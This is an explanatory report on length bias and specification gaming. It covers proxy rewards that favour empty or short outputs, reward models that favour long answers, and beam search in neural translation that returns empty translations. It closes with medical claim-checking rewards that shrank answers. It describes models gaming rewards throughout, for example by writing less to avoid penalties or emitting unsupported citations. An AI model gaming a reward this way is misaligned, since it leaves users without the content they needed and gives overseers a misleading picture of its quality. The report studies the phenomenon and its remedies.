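# Length bias in shaped rewards: why short outputs can earn more, and what it shows about specification gaming

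## How a reward can depend on the length of an output

Length bias is a change in an output's score that comes from its length and not from its quality. It matters in machine learning because developers train many text-writing systems by scoring their outputs and adjusting the systems towards whatever scored well. If short outputs score better just because they are short, training pushes the system towards them, and sometimes towards degenerate outputs, meaning empty, trivial or irrelevant ones that still score well. The bias can also favour long outputs, as it often has in chat assistants. In this report, "length bias" without a stated direction means bias towards short outputs.

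A short output can be a good one. For example, someone who asks for the boiling point of water wants a number and perhaps a remark about pressure. Shortness is a problem when an output scores higher because it leaves out content the reader needed.

### Training a language model by reward

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary and draws one. Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that uses rewards to improve behaviour, treats this as a chain of decisions. *Reward Gaming in Conditional Text Generation* (Pang, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2022) defines the state as the source text plus everything written so far, the action as the next token, and the policy as the rule that gives each action its probability in each state. Here the policy is the model itself. The rewards at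 each step add up to a total for the whole text, and training changes the policy to raise the average total. Often the only reward is a single score at the end.

At every step, the policy can choose the token that ends the text. It therefore controls the length of its output, and stopping early takes no skill.

Nobody can write down a formula for a good summary or a helpful answer, so trainers use a proxy reward, a score that stands in for what they want. In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) sort current proxies by the source of the signal, which can be a reward model fitted to human preferences, another AI model's verdict, or a program such as a unit test or a mathematics checker. More generally, a checker is any program or model that supplies the reward by judging an output or its parts. All these proxies discard information. Wang and colleagues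 give the example of a valid proof and a fabricated argument that receive the same score.

Specification gaming exploits that lost information. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues define it in *Specification gaming* (2020) as behaviour that meets the letter of an objective without bringing about the intended result. It is also commonly called "reward hacking". Suppose a teacher marks essays only by taking off one mark for each spelling mistake. A pupil who hands in three correctly spelled sentences of easy words will score higher than a classmate who hands in four good pages with two spelling mistakes. The pupil has broken no rule, but hasn't written the essay the teacher wanted.

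Many rewards that go wrong in this way are shaped rewards, which add partial credit or penalties to guide learning before the policy can do the full task. A model that has never produced a working program learns nothing from a reward for working programs, so its trainers may also reward partial progress. Krakovna and colleagues describe a boat-racing game, Coast Runners, in which designers gave the agent extra reward for hitting green blocks along the course. The boat circled, hitting the same blocks, and never finished the race. Extra rewards can change which policy is best unless they take a special form, known as potential-based. Penalties for detected errors are also a form of shaping, and they encourage short outputs in particular because an empty text has no errors to detect.

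### When a proxy is hackable

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the idea an exact form. Write $J_1(\pi)$ for the average total that a policy $\pi$ earns under the true reward, and $J_2(\pi)$ for its average total under the proxy. The two rewards are hackable, relative to a given set of policies, if the set contains policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

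$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi').$$

Switching from $\pi'$ to $\pi$ then raises the proxy reward and lowers the true reward. If the set contains no such pair, the proxy is unhackable.

They illustrate this with a cleaning robot in a house with three rooms, each worth one point to the owner when clean. A proxy that rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom but ignores the kitchen is unhackable, because a higher proxy score never comes with fewer clean rooms. A proxy that rewards cleaning only the attic is hackable, because it ranks a clean attic above a clean bedroom and kitchen together.

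The safe case holds only if the robot never acts randomly. Suppose one policy always cleans only the attic, which gives one clean room and a proxy score of 1. Another always cleans the kitchen and also cleans the attic nine times in ten, which gives an average of 1.9 clean rooms and a proxy score of 0.9. The proxy now ranks the worse policy higher. This can happen because a policy that acts randomly can give up a little of what the proxy rewards for much more of what it doesn't count.

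Skalse and colleagues prove that, over the set of all policies, including random ones, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is constant and so ranks all policies equally. This is because a policy's expected reward is a sum of how often it takes each action in each state, weighted by the rewards. Two such sums rank all policies the same way only if they imply the same trade-offs between these frequencies. Where the trade-offs differ, some small change in behaviour increases one reward and decreases the other. Restricting the set to policies that score close to the maximum, or to nearly deterministic ones, does not help, because both sets still allow small changes in every direction.

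For text, then, an unhackable proxy would have to penalize every error, omission and digression in proportion to its effect on the true reward, which no practical checker does. A simple example shows the problem with length without the theorem. Let the true reward be the number of right statements minus the number of wrong ones, and let the proxy be minus the number of wrong ones. An answer with nine right statements and one wrong one has a true reward of 8 but a proxy reward of −1, while an empty answer gets 0 on both.

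Skalse and colleagues call their own definition arguably too strict, and they warn that a hackable proxy is far from certain to lead to hacking. Their proofs assume finitely many states and actions. For any finite set of policies, there are always unhackable proxies that are neither constant nor equivalent to the true reward. They also point out that training is unlikely to find complicated behaviour, so some of the pairs of policies in the definition will never matter in practice. This last point hardly applies to length, because writing less is about the simplest change a text generator can make.

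### Three causes of misassigned reward

The theorem shows that bad trades exist but doesn't explain how a particular reward comes to contain one. Pang and colleagues studied rewards that a model learns from human annotations. They traced high scores for bad text to annotation errors, accidental patterns in the data, and outputs unlike anything in the data.

To study annotation errors, the researchers used Sudoku, where it is easy to check whether a grid is valid. A small model had to complete partly filled grids, and a classifier trained on a million labelled grids supplied the reward. Among the grids labelled valid, the researchers planted 500 invalid ones, 0.05% of the data, all ending in 7. The classifier still judged 99.3% of the test grids correctly, but it accepted all 1,000 sampled invalid grids that ended in 7. After reinforcement learning, about 85% of the model's completions ended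 in 7 and fewer than 15% were valid. A model trained to imitate the positive examples, including the planted errors, completed 74.7% of the grids correctly.

Accidental patterns can arise in training data without anyone making a mistake. Experts had marked the errors in a set of Chinese-to-English translations, and 98.3% of the ellipses in those translations fell outside any marked error. A reward model trained on the marks gave ellipses high scores. Pang and colleagues trained a translation system against this reward model, and more than three quarters of the system's sampled outputs eventually contained an ellipsis. Its BLEU score, a standard measure of overlap with a human translation, never got above 21.0, whereas plain imitation had reached 23.1.

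The third cause, covariate shift, produced a clear case of length bias in a summarisation task. The model had to summarise a cluster of news articles while staying faithful to each one, and its reward came from a faithfulness classifier that was right on 79% of held-out examples. The shortest summary in the classifier's training data had seven tokens, so nothing in that data determined how it should score shorter ones. Reinforcement learning moved the summariser into that range, and over 90% of its summaries came out at two tokens or fewer. Pang and colleagues concede that an article may technically entail such a summary, which asserts almost nothing that the article could contradict.

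The same gap in the data can also lengthen outputs. In another of their experiments, the reward was BLEURT, a learned measure of translation quality whose training data contained hardly any long or repetitive translations. Heavily repetitive translations scored 42.7 on average and mostly unrepetitive ones 42.3, and the long translations grew more repetitive as training went on. Like most such set-ups, this one used a KL penalty, which penalises the policy for moving away from the model it started as, but even a large penalty did not remove the repetition. All these experiments used small specialised models, and Pang and colleagues meant them to show that reward gaming can happen in text generation. They did not measure how easily it happens.

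### Scores made of many checks

A reward can favour short outputs even when every judgement behind it is accurate. This can happen whenever the score combines many checks and the policy controls how many there are. Suppose a checker tests each item in an output (claims, steps, lines of code), and each item fails independently with probability 0.05. There are three common ways to turn the verdicts into one number.

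| Items in the output | Chance that all items pass | Expected number of failures | Expected share that passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| 10 | 0.60 | 0.5 | 0.95 |
| 50 | 0.08 | 2.5 | 0.95 |

If each item passes independently with probability 0.95 and the reward requires all of them to pass, the chance of success is $0.95^{10} \approx 0.60$ for ten items and $0.95^{50} \approx 0.08$ for fifty, even though the writer is equally careful throughout. The drop is smaller when errors occur together, as they tend to in real texts, because one wrong premise causes errors in what follows from it. In the extreme case where the items all pass or all fail together, the chance stays at 0.95 whatever the length.

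If the penalty counts failures, its expected value is 0.5 for ten items and 2.5 for fifty, whether or not the failures are independent, because expected counts add. Suppose a right item adds $b$ to the reward and a wrong one subtracts $c$. Including an item that is right with probability $p$ then raises the expected reward whenever $pb > (1-p)c$. A pure penalty sets $b$ to zero, so any item that might be wrong lowers the expected reward, and the best policy is to write nothing.

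Averaging removes the effect of length when items are equally difficult. If each item passes with probability 0.95, the expected share that passes is 0.95 at any length. When items differ in difficulty, any item harder than the current average lowers the score, so the policy can score higher by leaving it out, even if the reader needs it. For example, three items that would pass with probabilities 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 average 0.6, while the first alone scores 0.9. This kind of average measures precision, the share of the output's content that is correct. It does not measure coverage, or recall, which is the share of what the output should contain that it does contain. In the example, dropping the two harder items raises expected precision from 0.6 to 0.9 but cuts the expected number of correct items from 1.8 to 0.9. Whether that is gaming or good judgement depends on what the reader asked for.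 If the question concerned only the first item, the short answer is better, but the score would favour it whatever the question was.

The average also depends on length, though more weakly, because it varies more for short outputs. A one-item output gets a perfect average 95% of the time and a fifty-item output 8% of the time, so a procedure that keeps only perfect outputs for further training will collect short ones even though the expected averages are equal. An empty output has no items that can fail, so it satisfies "all items pass" and receives no penalty under a count of failures. Its average is undefined, so the programmer must pick a value, and picking 1 gives an empty output the top score.

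When the number of checks does not depend on the policy's output, passing every check may still be hard, but writing less does not make it easier. For example, a test suite with fifty tests runs all fifty on a program of any length, and an empty program fails them.

How such differences in score affect a model depends on the training method. A common one for language models is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024) introduced in *DeepSeekMath*. For each prompt, the policy writes a group of outputs, and each output receives a reward $r_i$. An output's advantage is its reward minus a baseline, the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. Training makes the tokens of outputs with a positive advantage more probable and those of outputs with a negative advantage less probable, within a limit on how much credit a single change can earn.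 The older Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) trains a second network, called a critic, to estimate the baseline, and GRPO saves computing resources by using the group's scores instead. Only differences in reward within the group affect the advantages. For example, four answers with 0, 1, 2 and 3 detected errors, and rewards of 0, −1, −2 and −3, have advantages of about 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. Training reinforces the answer with no detected errors most strongly, even if it has almost no content. The usual formula, as given in *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026), also averages each output's contribution over its tokens, so length can also affect training separately from the reward.

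### Reward models that favour long answers

Reward models learned from human preferences have usually had the opposite bias, favoring longer answers. Such a model is trained on pairs of answers in which a person has marked the better one, and it learns to score that answer higher. Unlike an error checker, which can only subtract points, a person comparing two answers can give credit for what an answer contains, and longer answers often contain more.

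Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, measured how much of the apparent improvement from this kind of training came from longer answers. They used PPO to train a seven-billion-parameter model on three sets of preference data. On WebGPT, which contains long answers to open questions with human judgements, the average answer grew from 100 tokens to 230. The researchers then grouped answers by length into 20-token bands and compared rewards only within each band. Only 2% of the gain in reward remained on WebGPT, and 27% remained on a set of dialogues with machine-generated preferences. The figure was 53% on technical questions, where upvotes were used in place of judgements and answers were already close to the length limit.

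Singhal and colleagues also replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded only closeness to a target length. The WebGPT system trained this way won 56% of comparisons against the original model, and the one trained on the real reward model won 58%. The judges were language models, and the researchers warn that they may also favor longer answers. Such a bias cannot fully explain the result, because picking the longest of eight answers from the original model won only 48% of comparisons, even though those answers were longer than the length-trained system's (141 tokens versus 118). The researchers guess that the KL penalty ruled out padding by repetition, so the policy had to reach the target length with more descriptive text.

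Those results are from 2023 and come from models that are now old. In the preference data that *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) describes, chosen answers are still slightly longer on average, at about 956 characters compared with 940 for rejected ones. Researchers also still build tests for length bias. *BiasReducer* (2026) includes a test made of pairs in which the longer answer is at least 1.3 times as long as the other, has at least as much formatting, and lost the human vote.

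Reward models no longer all favour longer outputs. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models, four of them at or near the top of the public rankings, on grade-school mathematics problems. Each problem had a wrong answer, a correct answer of similar length (171 words on average) and a padded version of the correct answer (477 words). A sound reward model should prefer the correct answer to the wrong one equally often whether or not the correct answer is padded, but none of the five did. The oldest, a DeBERTa-based model published in 2023, could not tell right from wrong when the answers were of similar length, but picked the correct answer at a high rate when it was padded. Several newer models penalised padding so much that they preferred a concise wrong answer to a long correct one. Their developers had curated the training data to remove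 the preference for long answers, and Fein and colleagues interpret the result as overcorrection.

So the old rule of thumb holds for the DeBERTa model but fails, at least on arithmetic, for several of the models that trainers would choose today. It may still hold for those models on other tasks. On RewardBench 2, a general benchmark of chat, reasoning and safety questions, the reward from one of the overcorrected models, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, still rose with length, with a rank correlation of 0.27 compared with 0.61 for the DeBERTa model. Some of that correlation may reflect quality rather than length bias, since longer answers to open questions can be better, and a raw correlation cannot separate the two.

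## Machine translation scores that favour short sentences

Length bias is convenient to study in machine translation because researchers usually have a human translation of the same text, called a reference, for comparison. The length ratio is the number of words a system produces divided by the number in the reference. An average ratio clearly below 1 over thousands of sentences suggests that the system leaves things out, though a ratio below 1 on one sentence may only mean that it found a more concise wording.

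Two quite different scores have pushed this ratio down. The first is a version of the BLEU score, which served as a proxy reward when developers tuned translation systems. The second is the probability that a neural translation model assigns to every possible output, which guides the search for a translation after training.

### BLEU and its brevity penalty

BLEU compares a candidate translation with one or more references by counting n-grams, which are runs of $n$ consecutive words. For each $n$ from 1 to 4, the precision $p_n$ is the share of the candidate's n-grams that also occur in a reference. BLEU multiplies the geometric mean of the four precisions by a brevity penalty, BP:

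$$\text{BLEU} = \text{BP} \cdot (p_1 p_2 p_3 p_4)^{1/4}, \qquad \text{BP} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } c > r \\ e^{\,1 - r/c} & \text{if } c \le r \end{cases}$$

Here $c$ is the length of the candidate and $r$ the length of the reference. Precision alone would give a perfect score to a system that translated only the phrases it could translate with high confidence. The brevity penalty is BLEU's rough substitute for measuring coverage. A text half as long as its reference keeps only $e^{-1}$, or 37%, of its precision score. BLEU pools all these counts over a whole test set, called the corpus, before computing the score, so a sentence longer than its reference can make up for another that is too short. Researchers usually multiply the result by 100 and call the units BLEU points.

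### Partial credit for single sentences

In 2012 a typical translation system was statistical. It ranked possible translations by a weighted sum of scores, such as how common the English word sequence was, how well each phrase matched its source, and how many words the translation had. Developers tuned the weights so that the top-ranked translations did well on a set of sentences with reference translations. The dominant tuning method, minimum error rate training (MERT), optimized corpus-level BLEU but could handle only a handful of weights.

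Pairwise ranking optimisation (PRO) could handle thousands of features. In each round, the translation system lists its best candidates for each sentence under the current weights. PRO draws 5,000 random pairs of candidates per sentence, discards those whose scores are close, and keeps the 50 pairs with the largest differences. It then trains a classifier to pick the higher-scoring candidate in each pair, which gives the new weights.

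PRO therefore needs a score for each sentence on its own, and plain BLEU is a poor one. A candidate with no matching run of four words has $p_4 = 0$, which makes the whole product zero, however many shorter runs match. PRO used a smoothed version, BLEU+1, which adds one to the number of matches $m_n$ and to the number of n-grams $h_n$:

$$p_n = \frac{m_n + 1}{h_n + 1}$$

This is a shaped reward in the sense of the previous section, because it gives partial credit to candidates that plain BLEU would score at zero.

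Nakov, Guzmán and Vogel (2012), in *Optimizing for Sentence-Level BLEU+1 Yields Short Translations*, examined a known fault of the tuning method PRO, which was that systems tuned with it produced translations that were too short. Moses, a widely used translation toolkit, even had an option to run a few rounds of MERT after PRO to correct the length. They pointed out that BLEU+1 smooths the precisions but leaves the brevity penalty unchanged. The smoothing adds a matching n-gram, which implies an extra word in the reference, but the penalty still uses the original reference length. Smoothing therefore raises precision without increasing the penalty for being short, which favours short candidates with good precision.

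A small example shows the effect. Let the reference be "the two sides did not reach an agreement", which has eight words.

| Candidate | $p_1, p_2, p_3, p_4$ | BP | BLEU | BLEU+1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the two sides did not come to terms | 5/8, 4/7, 3/6, 2/5 | 1 | 0.517 | 0.587 |
| the two sides did reach an agreement | 7/7, 5/6, 3/5, 1/4 | 0.867 | 0.515 | 0.599 |

The full candidate is a good translation that is worded differently from the reference. The short one is missing the word "not", which reverses its meaning. BLEU scores the full candidate slightly higher, but BLEU+1 scores the short one higher. Smoothing multiplied the precision part by 1.14 for the full candidate and by 1.16 for the short one, while the brevity penalty stayed at 0.867. When two candidates have equal precision, an added match raises the shorter one's precision more because it has fewer matches.

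Adding one word to the reference length in the penalty as well makes the scores nearly equal, at 0.518 and 0.520. The shift is small and goes the other way for some pairs of candidates, so only an experiment can show whether it shortens translations overall.

### Tuning for Arabic–English translation

Nakov and colleagues ran that experiment on two Arabic–English datasets. NIST has four references per sentence, while IWSLT, a collection of talks, has one. They repeated the experiment on IWSLT with the tuning and test sets swapped. On the tuning data, length ratios were between 0.997 and 1.005 for systems tuned with MERT, and 0.981, 0.958 and 0.952 for those tuned with PRO.

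The table gives the length ratio on the tuning data for several versions of the score. The figures in brackets are the changes in test BLEU relative to standard PRO.

| Score that PRO used | NIST | IWSLT | IWSLT, sets swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU+1 | 0.981 | 0.958 | 0.952 |
| BLEU+1 with smoothed brevity penalty | 0.988 (+0.20) | 0.987 (+0.04) | 0.991 (+0.65) |
| The same, with grounded precision | 0.992 (+0.34) | 0.996 (−0.01) | 1.003 (+0.62) |
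| BLEU+1 with a bonus for extra length | 0.992 (+0.36) | 1.024 (−0.71) | 1.033 (−0.05) |
| Corpus-level BLEU | 1.000 (+0.14) | 1.000 (−0.14) | 1.000 (+0.29) |

The smoothed brevity penalty uses $r + 1$ in place of $r$, as in the example above. Grounding subtracts the score that a candidate with no matches would get, so such a candidate earns zero again. The bonus removes the cap on the brevity penalty, which can then exceed 1 for translations longer than the reference. On IWSLT, the bonus overcorrected and made translations too long.

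Smoothing cannot fully explain the short translations, since BLEU without smoothing still gave length ratios of 0.987, 0.970 and 0.953. Nakov and colleagues trace another part of the problem to scoring sentences one at a time. A sentence longer than its reference loses precision and gains nothing in return, even if the translation as a whole is too short and could use the extra words. If a sentence's score drops less for being slightly short than for being slightly long, each sentence ends up a little short, and the shortfalls add up. When the researchers gave PRO a corpus-level BLEU, computed against a running total from other sentences, the length ratio was 1.000 in all three settings.

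They also tried the reverse with MIRA, another tuning method, which normally uses a corpus-level score and had length ratios between 0.998 and 1.006. With sentence-level BLEU+1, its ratios fell to 0.986, 0.983 and 0.974. The score therefore causes most of the shortening with either method. MIRA's ratios stayed above PRO's, though, so PRO's way of choosing pairs may add some bias of its own. A direct test was inconclusive because choosing pairs at random, with no minimum score difference, moved the ratio noticeably on only one dataset.

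This is a small example of specification gaming. On the IWSLT tuning data, standard PRO scored 0.40 points higher than MERT on average sentence-level BLEU, which is closely related to the score PRO was optimising, but 0.28 points lower on corpus-level BLEU, the score the developers wanted to raise. The losses are small because the system could adjust only the weights of its components. Corpus-level BLEU is itself a proxy for what a reader would think of the translation.

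### The probability of a translation

Neural networks later replaced these statistical systems. Neural translation models write token by token, as language models do, and each token's probability depends on the source sentence $x$ and on the tokens so far. The probability of a whole translation $y$ is the product of these probabilities, or in logarithms a sum:

$$\log P(y \mid x) = \sum_{j=1}^{J} \log P(y_j \mid y_1, \dots, y_{j-1}, x)$$

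The last token is always a marker that ends the sentence. Each token's probability is less than 1, so its logarithm is negative, and every added token lowers the total. If a model gives each of 20 tokens a probability of 0.67, the total is about $20 \times (-0.40) = -8.0$. The empty translation contains only the end marker, so its total is the logarithm of a single probability. It scores lower than the 20-token translation only if that probability is below about 1 in 3,000, which has a logarithm of −8.0. For longer translations, the probability of the empty translation usually has to be even smaller.

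This score is used to search for outputs, not to train the model. Training raises the probability of human translations and never rewards the model for its own outputs, so the model doesn't learn to write less. Any gaming comes from the search, which looks for the highest-scoring output and may find one that scores high for a bad reason.

### Wider search, shorter output

There are far too many possible translations to check them all. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are more 20-token sequences than atoms in the observable universe. The usual shortcut is beam search, which keeps a list of the $k$ best partial translations, where $k$ is the beam width. At each step it extends every unfinished translation on the list by every possible token, scores the results and keeps the best $k$. Finished translations stay on the list while they rank among the best $k$, and the search ends when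 the top translation is a finished one. Beam search with $k = 1$ is called greedy search.

A wider beam finds translations with higher scores, but many of them are too short. A finished translation keeps its score, while the scores of unfinished ones fall with every token. A short translation that stays in the beam for a few steps therefore rises towards the top of the ranking. In a narrow beam, it is usually dropped at the step where it ends, because enough unfinished translations still score higher to fill the beam.

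*Correcting Length Bias in Neural Machine Translation* (Murray and Chiang, 2018) gives an example of this with a sentence about British women winning Olympic gold in rowing. The empty translation scores −10.1 and ranks 622nd at the first step, so a beam of 10 drops it at once and goes on to find a proper sentence. A beam of 1,000 keeps it, and by the third step the correct translation's score has already fallen below −10.1.

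On a Russian–English test set, widening the beam from 10 to 1,000 cut Murray and Chiang's BLEU score from 24.9 to 3.7 and the length ratio from 0.90 to 0.31. The system returned nothing for 37.3% of the sentences. In French–English translation, BLEU fell by more than ten points when the beam widened from 10 to 200. The drop was much smaller for short sentences. Even a beam of 1,000 lowered BLEU by less than 2 points on Russian sentences whose reference translations had ten words or fewer.

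Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, removed the shortcut. Adding tokens can only lower a translation's score, so once their search has found a finished translation, it can abandon any unfinished one with a lower score, along with all its continuations. This method finds the single most probable translation, but it is too slow for everyday use.

The most probable translation was empty for 51.8% of the 2,169 sentences in an English–German test set. Exact search, which always finds the most probable translation, scored 2.1 BLEU. Beam search with a beam of 10 scored 30.3 because it missed the most probable translation for 57.7% of the sentences. Three other network designs gave empty translations for between 25.8% and 47.7% of sentences, and the strongest model had the lowest rate. For nearly all sentences of more than 40 tokens, the most probable translation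 was empty.

Forbidding the empty translation did not solve the problem. When Stahlberg and Byrne required translations to be at least a quarter of the source length, many were only slightly longer than the minimum. The bias therefore favours short translations in general, and the empty translation is the extreme case.

### Why the empty translation scores so well

The training data contain no empty translations, so the model should learn that stopping immediately is practically impossible. Murray and Chiang attribute its failure to learn this to label bias, a weakness of models that assign probabilities one step at a time. The probabilities of all continuations of a partial text must sum to one, so if the model gives a beginning too much probability, later steps cannot remove the excess. A text that has ended has no further words to divide its probability among, so an early stop keeps the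 whole excess.

Shi, Xiao and Knight (2020), in *Why Neural Machine Translation Prefers Empty Outputs*, found two more specific causes. One is label smoothing, a common training technique that teaches the model to give wrong tokens a little probability to prevent overconfidence. In their German–English model, the average log-probability per token of the correct translation was −0.40 without smoothing and −0.51 with it. A 20-token translation therefore scores about −8.0 without smoothing, higher than the empty translation's −8.94. With smoothing, it scores about −10.2, lower than the empty translation's −9.41. In this model, smoothing made good translations less probable but did not make the empty one more probable. Even without smoothing, a beam search of width 512 returned an empty translation for 43.0% of the 200 test sentences, compared with 52.5% with smoothing.

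The larger cause was that sentences of every length share the same end marker, so the model must learn to make it likely at many different positions. The model then also gives it some probability at the first position, where it never occurred in training. Shi and colleagues tested this by giving each sentence length its own end marker, 512 in all, and the share of empty German–English outputs fell from 52.5% to 2.5%. They also removed English–German training pairs with unusual lengths, which made the right length easier to predict. When they kept only pairs with the more common half of target lengths, the share of empty outputs fell from 42.5% to 1.0%.

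The separate end markers raised the German–English length ratio from 0.26 to 0.74, but about a quarter of the text was still missing. Other short translations took the place of the empty one.

An empty translation can be the most probable output even if the model has no fault. Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2023), in *MAP's not dead yet*, imagine a scientific paper with $2^{100}$ equally good abstracts, where one training example in a trillion contains one of ten bad outputs instead. A perfectly trained model spreads nearly all its probability over the good abstracts, so each gets almost none, and each bad output is more probable than any good one. Long sentences resemble this case more closely than short ones because they have more good translations. In the Chinese–English model that Yoshida and colleagues examined, the probability of an empty output fell as source sentences grew longer, but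 much more slowly than the probability of any single good translation. The empty output was the most probable one for 57.7% of the sentences.

### Dividing by length, or paying for words

The most common correction is length normalisation, which divides the score by the number of tokens $m$:

$$s'(y) = \frac{\log P(y \mid x)}{m}$$

After dividing by length, the 20-token translation scores −0.51 and the empty one −9.41, based on Shi and colleagues' figures for the smoothed model. This division only changes how the search ranks finished outputs, unlike the averaging over tokens in GRPO, which affects training.

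Another correction adds a fixed bonus $\gamma$ for each word:

$$s'(y) = \log P(y \mid x) + \gamma m$$

With $\gamma = 0.6$, a token raises the score whenever the model gives it a probability above $e^{-0.6}$, about 0.55, so adding a token no longer always lowers the score. Murray and Chiang learn the bonus from about 1,000 sentences with reference translations. They translate the sentences, raise $\gamma$ if the outputs are too short on average, lower it if they are too long, and repeat. The table shows BLEU for their Russian–English system, with the length ratio in brackets.

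| Beam width | No correction | Length normalisation | Learned bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 24.9 (0.90) | 26.2 (0.96) | 26.5 (0.98) |
| 100 | 23.3 (0.84) | 26.3 (0.96) | 26.5 (0.98) |
| 1,000 | 3.7 (0.31) | 25.3 (1.02) | 25.7 (1.02) |

Both corrections remove nearly all of the damage from wide beams, which supports Murray and Chiang's view that the damage comes mostly from translations being too short. But the bonus has to be learned separately for each system and beam width. At a beam width of 10, the best value was 1.20 for French–English and 0.353 for English–French, even though both systems used the same design and data.

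A correct length does not guarantee a good translation. Stahlberg and Byrne used exact search to find the highest-scoring translations under length normalisation for a subset of their test sentences. Normalisation raised BLEU from 27.2 to 36.4, but ordinary beam search with a beam of 10 and no length correction reached 37.0. They conclude that normalisation gets the length about right but does not fix the model's underlying fault.

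### The case against seeking the most probable translation

Eikema and Aziz (2020), in *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?*, argue that much of the problem comes from searching for the most probable output ("MAP decoding"). They reject the label-bias explanation because label bias arises when a model must make choices before it has received all of its input, and a translation model has access to the whole source sentence at every step. More generally, they doubt that the most probable output is a good guide to what a model has learned.

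*From Decoding to Meta-Generation* (2024), a survey of methods for generating text, illustrates the point with a coin that lands heads 51% of the time. The most probable sequence of 100 flips is 100 heads, although nobody would expect to see it.

To find out what the models had learned, Eikema and Aziz randomly sampled translations from models that translated German, Nepali and Sinhala to and from English. The samples matched the reference translations reasonably well in length, while beam search usually produced shorter translations. In 1,000 samples per sentence, the empty translation appeared at least once for 2.8% to 33.3% of the test sentences, depending on the language pair. For those sentences, it appeared 1.2 times on average.

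An output can be rare and still rank first. In Shi and colleagues' average figures for German–English, the empty translation has a log-probability of −9.41, so the model would produce it about once in 12,000 samples. A 20-token reference translation scores lower, at −10.2, and would appear about once in 27,000 samples.

As an alternative, Eikema and Aziz recommend minimum Bayes risk decoding, which draws a set of samples and returns the one most similar, on average, to the others. An empty translation resembles none of the others, so it is not chosen even if it is the most probable. On METEOR, which measures overlap with a reference translation, this method scored 26.0 with 30 samples on the Nepali and Sinhala test sets, compared with 24.3 for beam search. On German it did worse than beam search, scoring 34.4 compared with 37.1.

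The objection is correct but incomplete. A search for the single highest score does turn a flaw of one part in thousands into a complete failure. But the model also contributes to the failure, since Shi and colleagues' end markers removed nearly all the empty outputs without changing the score that the search maximised.

### Translation by large language models

Large language models can still give an empty output the highest probability. Yoshida and colleagues ran exact search on LLaMA-7B, a general model from 2023, and found that its most probable response was empty for 70.7% of 1,000 prompts. The figures were 16% for Alpaca and 7.7% for Guanaco, two versions trained further to follow instructions. The prompts were general instructions, not translation tasks.

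Wide beams do less harm in newer translation studies. *Salute the Classic* (2024) tested a language model fine-tuned for German–English translation and found that wider beams increased word overlap with the reference and hardly changed COMET, a learned measure of translation quality. *Assessing the Impact of Typological Features on Multilingual Machine Translation* (2026) reports that about half of 124 target languages benefited from a beam of 7 in NLLB-200, a multilingual translation model. Wide beams can also cause problems other than short output. *Language-Informed Beam Search Decoding for Multilingual Machine Translation* (2024) links the losses in a multilingual system to output in the wrong language, which became more frequent as the beam widened.

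Many systems now sample many candidate translations and select one by minimum Bayes risk or with a quality estimator, a model that scores a translation without a reference, rather than by probability. In *When is more search useful?*, Garcia Gilabert, Sennrich and Martins (2026) drew 1,024 candidates per sentence from several current language models. For one model, 128 candidates gave about 60% of the sentences at least 95% of the gain available from the full set, and many of the rest kept improving with more candidates. The researchers measured the gains with COMET, which they also used to select translations in their minimum Bayes risk tests, so those gains may be partly specific to COMET.

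Quality estimators used to select translations can also be biased against long ones. In *Penalizing Length*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) extended professional translations, which they assumed were free of errors, from one segment (one or two sentences) to five. All six estimators they tested gave the longer passages lower scores, by 1.5 to 13.5 points out of 100 depending on the estimator and the language. Long translations without errors were rare in the training data for one estimator, MetricX-24, so it had learned to treat length as a sign of errors. Training it to predict errors per unit of length reduced the effect.

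That test compares passages with different amounts of content, but a system choosing among candidates compares translations of the same text. Zhang and colleagues collected 1,759 pairs of translations that two professional annotators had judged equally good, and checked how often each estimator scored the shorter one higher. CometKiwi, which Garcia Gilabert and colleagues used for selection, did so for 60.4% of the pairs translated into English and 50.4% of those translated from English. MetricX-24 did so for 51.9% and 56.4%. Gemini-2.5-Flash, a general language model used as a judge, scored the longer translation higher in nearly 60% of cases. The learned estimators thus have a mild bias towards short translations, which varies by language and is far weaker than the bias of the probability score.

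Language models also leave out content when they translate long documents. *What Does LLM Refinement Actually Improve?* (2026) limits its test documents to about 2,000 words, partly because earlier work found significant omissions in very long documents, even from strong commercial models. *Source-primed Multi-turn Conversation Helps Large Language Models Translate Documents* (2025) found that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fell clearly short of the reference length on the ten longest documents when it translated each in one go, and that the gap narrowed when it translated them one segment at a time. Neither study ties the omissions to a score that favours short outputs, and they may have other causes, such as difficulty keeping track of a long source text.

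## Medical answers rewarded claim by claim

A translation score gives one number to a whole sentence or passage. Developers of medical systems often want to check each claim, because one false statement in an otherwise good answer can harm a patient. A reward for the correct final answer does not do this. Chen, Zhang and Cai (2026), in *MedAgent-R1*, trained a model to look up evidence, summarise it with citations and then answer a medical question. When only the final answer earned a reward, accuracy rose from 69.6% to 74.6%, but the share of claims without a citation, or with one that did not support them, rose from 16.5% to 31.8%.

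The obvious remedy is to check every claim and reward the model for those that pass. *What Makes a Medical Checker Trainable?* (Ji, Kwak and colleagues, 2026) compared four checkers as training rewards. It came from the group that had earlier built *MedRAGChecker* (2026), a claim checker for evaluating finished systems. When the group trained with the strongest of the four, answers shrank to about a third of their former length.

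### The reward formula

Ji and colleagues used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open seven-billion-parameter model from Alibaba, on 1,513 medical questions. The model could search a collection of 26 million passages from medical abstracts, textbooks and reference articles. It could also send a draft to the checker. The system checked the final answer automatically unless the model had used up its allowed checks.

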